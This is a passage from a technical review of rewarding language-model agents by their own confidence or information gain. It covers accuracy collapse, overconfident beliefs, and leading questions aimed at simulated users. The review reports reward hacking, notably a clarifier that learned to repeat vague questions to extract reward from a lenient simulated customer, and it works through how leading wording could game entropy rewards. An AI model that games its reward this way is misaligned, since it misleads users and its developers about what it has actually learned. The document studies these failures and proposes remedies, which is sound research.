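Entropy weights each token by its probability, so tokens that are already unlikely barely affect it. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally and keeps rising as the unlikely ones become even less likely. With the self-certainty reward, 58 updates (about one pass through 7,500 competition problems) raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%. The 3-billion-parameter version rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% when Zhao and colleagues trained it on correct answers.

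They also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with each reward for two passes through the data. The two runs peaked at similar accuracy. The self-certainty run then held steady, while the entropy run declined and its responses grew longer.

Self-certainty still doesn't distinguish justified confidence from unjustified confidence. In the four-flight example, an agent that has learned the day, and so believes 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, scores 1.84 bits. The collapsed belief from the window-seat example, 0.97 on one flight and 0.01 on each of the others, scores 2.99 bits. If all four flights are still equally likely to be right, 2.99 bits is also the expected fall in the log-probability of the true flight, because the two formulas are then the same. Self-certainty held up better in these runs because it was harder to raise with repetition, but repetition is a separate problem from belief collapse.

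Intuitor also failed under some conditions. When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty directly as a loss, without blocking gradients, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a 7-billion-parameter model improved briefly and then got worse, but it trained stably at 1 × 10⁻⁶. They also report that incomplete questions can push a model towards repetitive text, because it may be more confident writing its own problems than answering one that has no answer. The damage was usually small, and models recovered on cleaner data. An agent that learns to ask for clarification has to train on many incomplete questions, such as a request to book a flight "next week".

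### Early gains followed by decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained on the same 7,500 problems and followed their models for 80 updates. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, often to below where it started. The results on MATH500, in per cent, were:

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
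| Qwen2.5-3B | token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

The pattern has exceptions. The model with extra mathematical training kept improving throughout. Training on token entropy also raised Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score by nearly 20 points, but in the same run its score on the harder AIME 2025 problems rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8%.

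The first row of the table conflicts with Zhao and colleagues, who found that training on self-certainty kept the same 3-billion-parameter model near its peak for two passes, or roughly 117 updates. The prompts may partly explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues told the model to stop as soon as it had answered, but the prompt Zhang and colleagues report has no such instruction. Whatever the cause, the stability of self-certainty depends on details of the set-up.

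Zhang and colleagues also examined what had improved early in training. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 updates it gave 289 right answers, all but one correctly formatted. After 40 updates it gave 261. (Their text gives the last figure as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) This model's early gain was therefore almost entirely in formatting, and its mathematics got slightly worse.

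One proposed explanation for the later decline is that the model uses fewer words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which tend to appear where it is uncertain and about to reconsider. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates of self-certainty training. Using fewer of them can help at first. On one problem about polynomial remainders, the untrained model found the correct answer, −13x + 3, and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates of entropy training, it gave the answer and stopped. After 80, it added up the terms in x wrongly, answered −5x + 3, and didn't check.

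### When collapse sets in

The theory of sharpening proposed by He et al. predicts that such rewards amplify whatever answer a model already favours. In longer experiments, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first the model matched or beat one trained on correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

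They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of attempts for five confidence rewards. Nearly every setting eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Self-certainty and majority agreement declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass.
- Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers the product.
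- Both entropy rewards led to repetition, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

How soon a model collapses depends heavily on the starting model. With deliberately aggressive settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. A short run with rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a confidence reward is safe. Intuitor's main experiment ran for 58 updates, so it would have missed a collapse at 100.

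Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse after 600 updates on 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more. This may help explain RENT's results on AIME and AMC, which have 30 and 83 problems. He and colleagues suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems without changing much else. After 600 updates, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

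### Why both can happen

Suppose a model's most common answer is right on seven problems out of ten, and it gives that answer in 60% of attempts. On the other three problems, it gives the right answer in 20% of attempts. A single attempt is then right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48% of the time. If training sharpens the model until it always gives its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, even though the model has learned no mathematics. It also becomes certain of its wrong answers to the other three problems.

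He et al. saw this kind of sharpening when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. In 22 cases the model became more certain of the answer it started with, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Sharpening explains why accuracy rises early and then plateaus, but it doesn't by itself explain a collapse. In the example, accuracy would level off at 70%. The theory assumes that the model's favourite answer never changes. He and colleagues report evidence for this assumption, but it can't hold throughout a run that collapses. They date collapse to the point where the reward agrees with the correct answer less than 1% of the time, so many favourites that started out right must have changed by then.

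A plausible cause is that all problems share the same weights, so an update that makes the model more certain about one problem also affects the others, and the reward does nothing to restore a correct answer once it is lost. Updates can also improve answers to other problems. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where training mostly reinforced wrong answers, its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. But the same two had also done so in the earlier experiment, so they were probably easy to change.

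When the user's intent is hidden, sharpening can raise accuracy and still be harmful. Suppose 40% of people who send a request want the Monday morning flight and 20% want each of the three others. An agent that books in those proportions is right 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of the time, while an agent that always books Monday morning is right 40% of the time. A developer who tracks only accuracy would see an improvement. But if the agent's belief in Monday morning has risen from 0.4 to 0.97, its average log-probability for the right flight has fallen from −1.92 to −4.00 bits. It also has almost no measured uncertainty left to reduce, so it has little reason to ask the two questions that would have made it right every time.

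Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more open to miscalibration and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. An agent that asks questions gets independent evidence from the user's replies, but this protects it only if the reward depends on the content of those replies. A reward for reducing entropy doesn't necessarily do so.

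### Belief entropy in a memory agent

Agents that gather information over many turns are closer to the flight example. Liu and colleagues' memory agent, for instance, earns a reward for low entropy when it answers a question about its progress. Before training on that reward, the change in entropy correlated with accuracy at −0.684. Entropy fell as evidence came in during successful attempts, but stayed level or rose during failed ones.

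A correlation like this may not survive once training rewards low entropy, because the agent then has a reason to write confident summaries without finding the evidence. Suppose it makes 100 attempts, half of them ending with low entropy, and training then teaches it to write confident summaries in 40 of the 50 attempts that used to end with high entropy:

| | Low entropy, right | Low entropy, wrong | High entropy, right | High entropy, wrong | Correlation of low entropy with success |
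|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| After training | 48 | 42 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

The agent is right in 50 attempts both times, but its average entropy is now much lower, and low entropy is now a weak indicator of whether the answer is right.

This didn't happen to Liu and colleagues' agent. Over 500 test attempts, the correlation was stronger after training than in an agent trained on outcomes alone. That is good evidence for their method as they used it, but not for its use on groups of attempts whose rewards differ only in the entropy term.

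One of their variants did worse than training on outcomes alone. Instead of the question about progress, the training system asked the agent for its final answer after each summary and rewarded low entropy in the reply. This entropy also correlated with accuracy, at −0.54, but the agent scored 78.17, compared with 80.47 for training on outcomes alone and 82.98 for the standard question. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward encouraged the agent to become confident before it had collected enough evidence. The difference is small and comes from one model at one context length, but is in the direction the belief-collapse calculation predicts.

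Prabhudesai and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence in the last few tokens of a solution, where the answer is, tracked accuracy best. The two results are compatible. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that is unsure at the end has probably made a mistake. An agent that is halfway through its reading, or hasn't yet asked the user anything, ought to be unsure of the answer, and a reward for certainty at that point penalises it for correctly being unsure.

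### Stubborn beliefs without a confidence reward

Liu and colleagues build on a 2025 study, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, which attributes failures on long tasks to a growing gap between an agent's belief and the true state of the task. Several of the same researchers then found, in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), that training agents on final outcomes alone can make them worse at using evidence, even with no reward for confidence. In one task, adapted from the medical benchmark MediQ, the agent reads a short case description, questions a simulated patient, and chooses between possible answers. It states a score for each possible answer as it goes, so its beliefs are visible.

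The outcome reward rose during training, but the agent's questions did not bring in more new facts per turn. To see whether the agent was using the replies at all, Zou and colleagues replaced every one of them with "Unknown":

| | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Even without any information from the patient's replies, the trained agent scored well above the untrained agent with full replies. Training improved the score by 19.75 points with real replies and by 25 points without them, so the whole gain could have come from better use of the opening description. During training, a measure of how consistently the agent stuck to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

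Some of this consistency may be justified, since the agent should change its mind less often if its first judgement is right more often. But the replies still contained useful information, and the agent gained about half as much from them as before. The test probably used a separate run, because its scores differ from those in the study's main results, where the same kind of training reached 50.50 with one model and 63.50 with another.

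Zou and colleagues explain the problem as a deadlock between asking and updating. Suppose an agent asks about the day, hears "Monday", and books Thursday evening anyway because that was its first guess. The question was good, but the attempt fails, so training doesn't reinforce asking it. If the agent instead asks about window seats, it gets no useful evidence for learning to update better. Zou and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by keeping the agents' questions fixed and replacing their belief updates with better ones, such as hand-written rules. The link between informative questions and reward became much stronger.

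They also give a theorem. Write $I$ for how much a perfect Bayesian would learn from the agent's questions, and $C$ for how much the agent's own belief in the truth rises, counting only the rises. When both are small, one update of size $\eta$ can improve them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. An agent that is bad at both therefore improves slowly at both. The theorem rests on several assumptions about how beliefs and rewards are connected, and it implies a long delay, not a permanent trap.

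This complicates the case against self-measured rewards, because if an agent trained on outcomes plus an entropy drop ends up with beliefs that are hard to change, either reward could be responsible. To tell which, a developer needs a run trained on outcomes alone. The two rewards could also reinforce each other, since outcome training can teach an agent to settle on an answer before it has asked anything, and an entropy reward then encourages it to become more certain of that answer.

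Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, leaves the outcome reward unchanged and shifts credit between turns. A question gets extra credit if the reply contains new evidence and loses credit if it doesn't. A belief update gets extra credit if it raises the agent's confidence in the correct answer, which is available during training. On MediQ, this raised the Qwen2.5-7B agent's score from 50.50 to 61.25. On a task where the agent infers a user's preferences from comparisons between items, its score rose from 18.33 to 80.33.

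Single results of this kind are noisy, however. When Zou and colleagues randomly reversed a tenth of the credit signals on the preference task, the agent scored 40.0, and when they reversed a fifth, it scored 65.0. With half reversed, the signals carried no information, but the agent still scored 30.3, 12 points more than without AREW. This kind of variation is too small to explain the rise to 80.33, but it might explain the gain of about 11 points on MediQ.

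## How leading and confirmatory yes-or-no questions earn reward

A policy can also raise its measured certainty by asking questions that are likely to get a yes. A confirmatory question is a yes-or-no question about the intent the policy already favours, such as "Is it the Monday morning flight?" A leading question, such as "You'll want Monday morning, won't you?", presupposes or invites a particular answer. Many questions are both, but a leading question doesn't have to be a yes-or-no question. "What time on Monday shall I book?" is leading because it takes the day for granted.

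Checking a guess is often sensible, and the reward for it is fair if the user is truthful and the belief estimator updates correctly. The reward is too high when users agree too easily or when the question's wording alone shifts the belief.

### What a truthful yes is worth

Anyone who knows a truthful user's intent can predict the reply to a yes-or-no question exactly. The expected information gain is therefore just the entropy of the reply. If the probability of a yes is $p$, this is

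$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The expected information from a yes-or-no question is highest, at 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely. It falls to 0.47 bits when yes is already 90% likely, and to 0.19 bits at 97%.

Most of that small amount comes from the unlikely no, when an honest confirmation question catches a mistake. Suppose two flights remain and the policy assigns probability 0.9 to the Monday morning flight. If that flight is correct, a yes raises the log-probability of the true flight by only 0.15 bits. If it is wrong, a no raises it by 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, of which the no contributes 0.33.

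A confirmatory question can still be the best yes-or-no question available. Once one flight has at least half the probability, no yes-or-no question about the choice of flight splits the probability more evenly than asking about that flight alone. If the Monday morning flight has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, "Is it the Monday morning flight?" is worth 0.88 bits and "Is it on Monday?" only 0.72. The open question "Which flight would you like?" is worth more than either, the full 1.36 bits, if the user answers it completely.

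Language models seldom ask open questions unprompted. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3.3 70B identify everyday objects by questioning another instance of the model that knew the answer. The model found the object in 39.4% of games when it could ask anything, and 94.1% of the questions it chose were yes-or-no questions. It succeeded in 32.1% of games when it could ask only yes-or-no questions. When every question except a direct guess had to be open, it succeeded in 97.4%, and the average number of questions in successful games fell from 23.3 to 8.3. Some of that improvement may reflect how much the answerer gives away when answering open questions.

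Hutson and colleagues also measured information gain, using a separate model to score the concepts that each question and reply support, such as "metal". The gain is how far the resulting distribution over concepts moves. They report open questions at 0.12 standard deviations above the overall mean and yes-or-no questions at 0.12 below it. These figures can't both be deviations from the mean of all questions, because most of the questions were yes-or-no. The gap between them is easier to interpret, and at 0.24 standard deviations it is modest.

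### An answerer who agrees too easily

Suppose two flights remain, each with probability 0.5, and the policy asks whether the user wants Monday morning. The user always says yes if that is right, but also says yes 60% of the time if it is wrong, perhaps out of politeness or inattention. A yes then comes 80% of the time, and the correct belief in Monday morning after hearing it is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. A no settles the matter. The question is worth

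$$1 - 0.8\,H(0.625) \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the belief estimator puts the probability of false agreement at only 5%. After a yes, its confidence in Monday morning rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%, and it records an entropy drop of 0.72 bits. After a no, it records a drop of 1 bit. The average is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.78 bits, more than three times the question's actual information gain. After a yes, the policy books Monday morning with 95% confidence and is wrong 37.5% of the time.

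This reward is too high, but it doesn't train the policy to ask leading questions. With only two flights left, a no earns more than a yes, so a neutral question that lets more users honestly answer no would score higher. When a no leaves several possibilities open, the incentive reverses and leading the user to a yes scores higher.

Take the belief of 0.7 on Monday morning and 0.1 on each of the others, with the same trusting estimator. A yes now lowers entropy by 1.18 bits, while a no raises it by 0.23. The policy can ask neutrally and get a truthful reply, or use leading words that produce false agreement 60% of the time:

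| Wording | Chance of a yes | Actual information | Recorded entropy drop | Expected change in log-probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.76 bits | +0.86 bits |
| Leading | 88% | 0.24 bits | 1.01 bits | −0.14 bits |

The leading question earns a third more reward than the neutral question but provides only about a quarter as much information. Training on the entropy drop would therefore favour the leading question, whereas a reward for belief in the true intent would favour the neutral one.

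The exploit works only if the estimator gives a reply to a leading question as much weight as a reply to a neutral one. A careful listener would treat a yes to "You'll want Monday morning, won't you?" as weak evidence, and an estimator that reads the whole conversation could do the same. If the policy is its own estimator, outcome rewards may even train it to discount such replies, because bookings based on false agreement fail, whereas a reward for entropy reduction pushes it to take them at face value.

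The reward formula that Sun and colleagues use for Nous, their diagram agent, treats every reply as true. If four possible layouts had probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a yes to the most likely one would earn the full 1.36 bits of uncertainty, whether or not the answer was true. A no would earn nothing, because the formula has no term for a reply that only rules out one layout. The risk was small in their own training because the simulated user had the true specification and replied from templates. A developer who reused the formula with less reliable users would give the full reward for false agreement.

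Asking for permission can also score well under InfoPO, which rewards the policy for how much a reply changes its next action. Suppose the policy asks "Shall I book Monday morning?" and the user always says yes. The policy then books with probability 0.95. If the training system replaces the reply with the placeholder "No information found.", the policy books with probability 0.1 and otherwise asks again. Ignoring length normalisation, the expected reward is about 2.9 bits, although a reply that is always yes carries no information. The reward comes entirely from the difference between how the policy acts after the yes and how it acts after the placeholder. These probabilities are invented, and Kong and colleagues did not test permission questions separately.

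### Whether simulated users agree too readily

Language models that play the user in training may agree too much. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) warns that language models tend to express opinions that match the user's. For example, a model's answer to "I should go to the restaurant instead of the movie, right?" may change when the two options are swapped. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that user simulators inherit this tendency, though its own finding is only that simulated customers stay willing to buy in the particular cases where real customers lose interest.

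*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with people. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which kept cooperating when the agent made mistakes. The higher success rate is consistent with false agreement, but simulators also volunteered more information, and success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

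Other results are mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) had simulators write the user's next message in real conversations. Real users pushed back more when the assistant had challenged their position than when it had endorsed it. The main GPT simulator's pushback differed far less between the two cases, and it tended to repeat its request instead. Whether it disputed the assistant's position depended mostly on whether that position was judged incorrect, and it even corrected the user position it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like people.

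A simulator that disputes false facts may still go along with leading questions about its preferences. It can use general knowledge to reject a false claim about history, but only its instructions contradict the claim that it wants to fly on Monday.

Language models also don't share the human tendency to agree with survey questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause, with yes-or-no versions of the same question. The models leaned towards no, even when no meant agreement. This result may not carry over to simulated users, which play a role and have a conversation to follow, but it is a reason not to assume that every simulator says yes too often.

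The calculation depends on how often a simulated user with a written intent says yes to a question that names a different intent, but none of these experiments measures this. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) has a related test, in which the assistant turns down the user's question and a judge records whether the simulator accepts the assistant's suggestion or repeats its original question. A developer could adapt this test by giving the simulator Thursday evening as its intent, asking about Monday morning in several wordings, and counting how often it says yes.

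Developers can also prevent false agreement by not letting the language model choose between yes and no. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes CoSearcher, a simulator for questions of the form "Are you looking for this?" One component checks whether the named option matches the true intent, so the choice doesn't depend on how persuasive the question sounds. Another decides how helpful the reply should be, from "No" to "No, but you are close".

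Instructions to a language model are a weaker safeguard. The simulator in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is told to answer only from a written statement of the intended meaning, and to call a question irrelevant if the background can't answer it. Li and colleagues tell their simulator how to handle vague and irrelevant questions, but give it no rule for a question that names the wrong option.

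A simulator may not follow its instructions even when they are right. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous cases by hand and found that a 7-billion-parameter simulator answered consistently with its intent in all eight, but a 3-billion-parameter simulator did so in only one. When asked which period it meant, the smaller simulator answered "Fiscal Year 2019", although its intent was the first to second quarter. It may have copied this answer from its instructions, which include the same words as an example. The questions were open-ended, so the simulator's errors were not cases of wrongly agreeing with a suggested answer.

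#### Two answers about a red apple

Auzina and colleagues publish transcripts of two Twenty Questions games in which the secret word was "honeycrisp", an apple variety. In one, their 1.7-billion-parameter agent asked whether the word was "a type of red apple, like a Granny Smith or a Fuji apple", and the simulated answerer replied yes. In the other, their 4-billion-parameter agent asked about "a red apple, such as a Granny Smith, Gala, or Red Delicious apple", and the answerer replied no.

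Both replies are defensible, because a honeycrisp is partly red, a Granny Smith is green, and the answerer's instructions allow only yes or no to a valid new question that doesn't mention the secret. The answerer was also inconsistent about trees. In one game it answered yes to a question that mentioned "a fruit tree", and in the other it answered no to a question that listed "apple tree".

The answerer rejected more than ten questions in the 4-billion-parameter agent's game, so it did not simply agree with everything. In a related game about the Indian city of Ujjain, it denied that the city was in India and then, in its next reply, placed it in central India.

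Random errors make questions less informative but give the policy no particular incentive to lead the answerer. But if small changes in wording reliably reverse the reply, the policy can learn which wording earns more reward. The transcripts don't show whether this happened, because each agent asked its question after a different history.

### How the question's wording moves the belief

A question can change a language model's belief before anyone answers. Suppose all four flights start at 0.25, and reading "Is it the Monday morning flight?" raises the estimator's belief in that flight to 0.5. Naming the option has made it more prominent, though the question contains no new evidence about the user. A yes then raises the belief to 0.9.

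Write $b$ for the belief before the question, $b_q$ for the belief after reading the question but not the reply, and $b'$ for the belief after both. The rise in log-probability of the true intent splits into two parts:

$$\log_2\frac{b'(y^*)}{b(y^*)} = \underbrace{\log_2\frac{b_q(y^*)}{b(y^*)}}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\log_2\frac{b'(y^*)}{b_q(y^*)}}_{\text{reply}}$$

If Monday morning is right, the wording contributes 1 bit and the reply 0.85, for a total of 1.85.

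Deng and colleagues reward the combined effect of the question and reply on the model's belief, because they compare its belief with both present to its belief with neither. Their derivation assumes that the question's wording contributes nothing because the user's goal exists before the question. The goal does exist beforehand, but the wording may still change the model's estimate of it. Li and colleagues remove only the reply and keep the question, so they reward only the reply's effect.

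Paying for the reply alone seems cleaner, but it introduces a different error. Suppose naming a flight always raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers each of the others to 1/6. The user replies truthfully, and after a no the estimator correctly gives the three remaining flights 1/3 each:

| | Named flight is right (1 in 4) | Named flight is wrong (3 in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.19 |
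| Reply | +0.85 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| Question and reply together | +1.85 | +0.42 | +0.77 |

The question is worth 0.81 bits. Paying for the question and reply together comes close. Paying for the reply alone gives too much, because a no gets credit for repairing the damage done by the wording. If the starting belief is accurate, the average overpayment is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^*\sim b}\left[\log_2\frac{b(y^*)}{b_q(y^*)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,b_q)$$

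which is never negative. As with the placeholder gap, the point of comparison has moved.

A policy could exploit this by suggesting something the user will probably reject. Suppose the estimator gives Thursday evening a probability of 0.1, and asking "So it's Thursday evening?" raises it to 0.5. A truthful yes or no then doubles the probability of the true flight and earns 1 bit, although the question is worth only 0.47 bits.

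Under Deng and colleagues' baseline, this trick earns nothing extra. All the questions in a group start from the same conversation and the same belief, so only the final belief can make their rewards differ. Wording that pushes the final belief towards a guess gains reward when the guess is right and loses it when the guess is wrong. If the starting belief is accurate, the losses outweigh the gains on average.

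This advantage depends on scoring the true intent. If the reward were the drop in entropy, naming Monday morning in the question would lower the entropy from 2 bits to 1.79 and earn 0.21 bits whether or not the guess was right. Including the question when measuring the baseline entropy would remove that reward, but the policy could still gain by writing a question that made the estimator less certain before the reply.

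These belief shifts are all invented, and there is little evidence about real ones. Deng and colleagues give two examples from one conversation about exchanging shoes. A question that repeated the colour, material and size and asked the user to confirm the exchange scored −0.054, while a question about the missing payment method scored 0.650. The first question earned no reward, but its details were already in the conversation, so the example doesn't show what happens when a question introduces a new guess.

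Results from Hutson and colleagues weakly suggest that a question's wording can itself shift a model's belief. Direct guesses such as "Is the object a table?" scored 0.08 standard deviations above average on a measure of how far the model's belief moved, but 0.13 below average on a measure of how many candidate objects the answer eliminated. Merely mentioning a table may have shifted the belief, but the pattern could also come from other differences between the measures, such as gaps in the database used to eliminate candidates.

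Developers could directly measure the effect of a question's wording by computing the agent's belief after the question and again after the reply. This would take one extra calculation per turn and no additional conversations.

#### What policies have learned about wording

No published study appears to show a policy learning from an information reward to ask leading questions. In the closest case, from Auzina and colleagues, the agent learned to include lists of examples in its questions. In a typical question, it asks whether the secret word is a vegetable, such as a carrot, an onion or a potato. The agent wins if its question mentions the secret word, so the list gives it several guesses in one turn, and the reply still reveals whether the category is right.

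This shows that training can shape wording to suit the answerer's rules. It isn't evidence of leading, because the examples earn reward by naming the secret, not by persuading the answerer to say yes. The reward for belief may also have contributed, since it counts the question and reply together, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the reward for winning.

Some policies trained by Li and colleagues asked a question and then wrote a plausible answer themselves instead of waiting for the user. Such failures became about twice as common when the researchers removed the reward for asking at the right time. An estimator that mistook the invented answer for the user's could become more confident without any reply. The researchers' baseline keeps the policy's text and removes only the user's reply, so the invented answer would earn no direct credit.

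### Leading and confirmatory questions between people

People's answers depend on wording too. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. The average estimate was 40.5 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed into" and 31.8 when it used "contacted".

In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer asked students a week after they watched the film whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students who had read "smashed into" said yes, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit" and six of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

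The second experiment matters for agents that learn from real users. A simulated user's intent stays in its instructions whatever the policy asks, so a developer can detect a false yes by checking them. To find out a real person's intent, a developer usually has to ask again later, and the leading question may have influenced that answer too. However, the students were recalling an event, and a traveller with a fixed appointment on Thursday is probably harder to influence.

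Questions that expect a yes can be good tests of a hypothesis, so preferring them is not necessarily a bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) distinguish testing cases where a hypothesis predicts a yes from trying to protect the hypothesis. They show that these positive tests can be the best way to expose an error, particularly when the property in question is rare. In the flight example, if Monday morning has a probability of 0.7, asking about it reveals a mistake 30% of the time, while asking about one of the other flights does so only 10% of the time.

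Positive tests fail when the truth is broader than the hypothesis. In Peter Wason's task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Someone who suspects "numbers that rise by two" may propose 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. But the rule is any increasing sequence, so more tests of the same kind will also get a yes and never reveal the mistake.

The same thing can happen when a traveller answers truthfully and without pressure. Someone who prefers Monday evening but could manage the morning will say yes to "Would Monday morning suit you?" An estimator that treats this answer as proof of a preference becomes overconfident. "Which of the four would you prefer?" avoids the problem because it makes the traveller compare the options.

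### Confirmation before a costly action

The number of bits a question provides doesn't depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the agent is 90% sure it has the right flight, the ticket is non-refundable and costs $300, and answering a question costs the user about $2 in time. Booking immediately has an expected loss of 0.1 × $300 = $30. A truthful answer to a confirmation question removes almost all of that loss, so asking is worth about $28 after subtracting the user's time, although it provides only 0.47 bits. Asking whether the user wants a window or an aisle seat may provide a full bit, but if changing seats is free, the answer is worth almost nothing.

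This way of valuing a question, by how much it improves the eventual decision minus the burden of asking, is called value of information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies it to agents that ask for clarification. A reward based on bits alone would favour the seat question.

Deng and colleagues warn that premature actions by an agent can cause irreversible mistakes. Yet their reward scored the request to confirm the shoe exchange slightly below zero, which is the score for not asking. That is reasonable if the user has already been clear and the shop accepts returns. But if the exchange were final, training on this reward alone would still not encourage the agent to check.

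High stakes also make neutral wording more valuable. If the user falsely agrees 60% of the time, confirming the $300 booking catches only 40% of the mistakes and saves $12 in expected losses, or $10 after the cost of asking. "I have Monday morning at 8:10, non-refundable. Is that the flight you want, or would you prefer another?" makes it easier for the user to say no than "Monday morning, as usual?"

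Developers can make the outcome reward reflect how much harm a wrong action does. They can also require confirmation before any purchase and leave that question out of the information reward. The policy then earns no extra reward for steering the user towards a yes, and it isn't penalized for checking a booking it already expects to be right.

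## Vague questions and answerers that reveal too much

Overconfidence and leading questions raise the reward by distorting the measured belief. Even when every belief is accurate, a policy can earn a high reward for poor questions if the simulated user reveals information that a real user would not.

Deng and colleagues encountered this problem while training their clarifier, a small model that reads the conversation after each of another agent's tool calls and decides whether to ask the user something. The tasks come from τ-Bench (the predecessor of τ²-Bench), in which a language model plays a customer with a hidden instruction. In one task, the customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card.

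The standard prompt tells the simulated customer to reveal information gradually. In preliminary experiments, the customer treated questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part of its instruction. The clarifier quickly converged on repeating such vague questions. Its reward was high, but Deng and colleagues report that the strategy produced unnatural loops of dialogue and failed in harder scenarios that needed precise questions. They give no figures for how often the clarifier asked vague questions or how much its success suffered. Even so, this is the best-documented case of a policy exploiting a reward for information gain.

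### Why the reward was high

The clarifier really was learning what the customer wanted. Suppose a simulated traveller wants the Monday morning flight and reveals one detail each time it hears "Anything else?" The first reply, "Monday", leaves two of the four flights and earns the clarifier 1 bit. The second, "in the morning", leaves one flight and earns another bit. A perfect Bayesian would gain the same 2 bits, and the log-probability of the true flight also rises by 2 bits, so neither a better belief estimator nor a reward based on the true intent would expose the problem.

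The fault is in the answerer, because a question's expected information gain depends on how the answerer replies. The same question can yield 1 bit from one user and nothing from another. If real travellers answer "Anything else?" with "No, that's all" whichever flight they want, their reply gives no information about the flight.

With a cooperative answerer, a vague question can even score higher than a specific one, because a specific question can miss. Suppose each missing detail is worth 1 bit, and the policy manages to ask about a detail that is still missing 70% of the time. Suppose also that a real user volunteers a missing detail one time in five when asked a vague question:

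| Question | Simulated user who always reveals the next detail | Real user |
|---|---|---|
| "Anything else?" | 1 bit | 0.2 bits |
| A question about one detail | 0.7 bits | 0.7 bits |

Training favours vague questions whenever the answerer is more likely to volunteer a missing detail than the policy is to ask for one specifically. Vague questions are probably also easier to learn, since the same one works in every conversation and the policy doesn't have to identify what is missing.

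### A stricter simulated user

Deng and colleagues responded with a stricter prompt for the simulated customer. The strict customer answers generic questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the clarifier to be more specific. It reveals task details only when a question is specific and relevant. It also replies "Who are you talking to?" if the clarifier outputs placeholder text instead of a question, which suggests that some early versions did so. Deng and colleagues used the strict customer for training and the standard one for testing.

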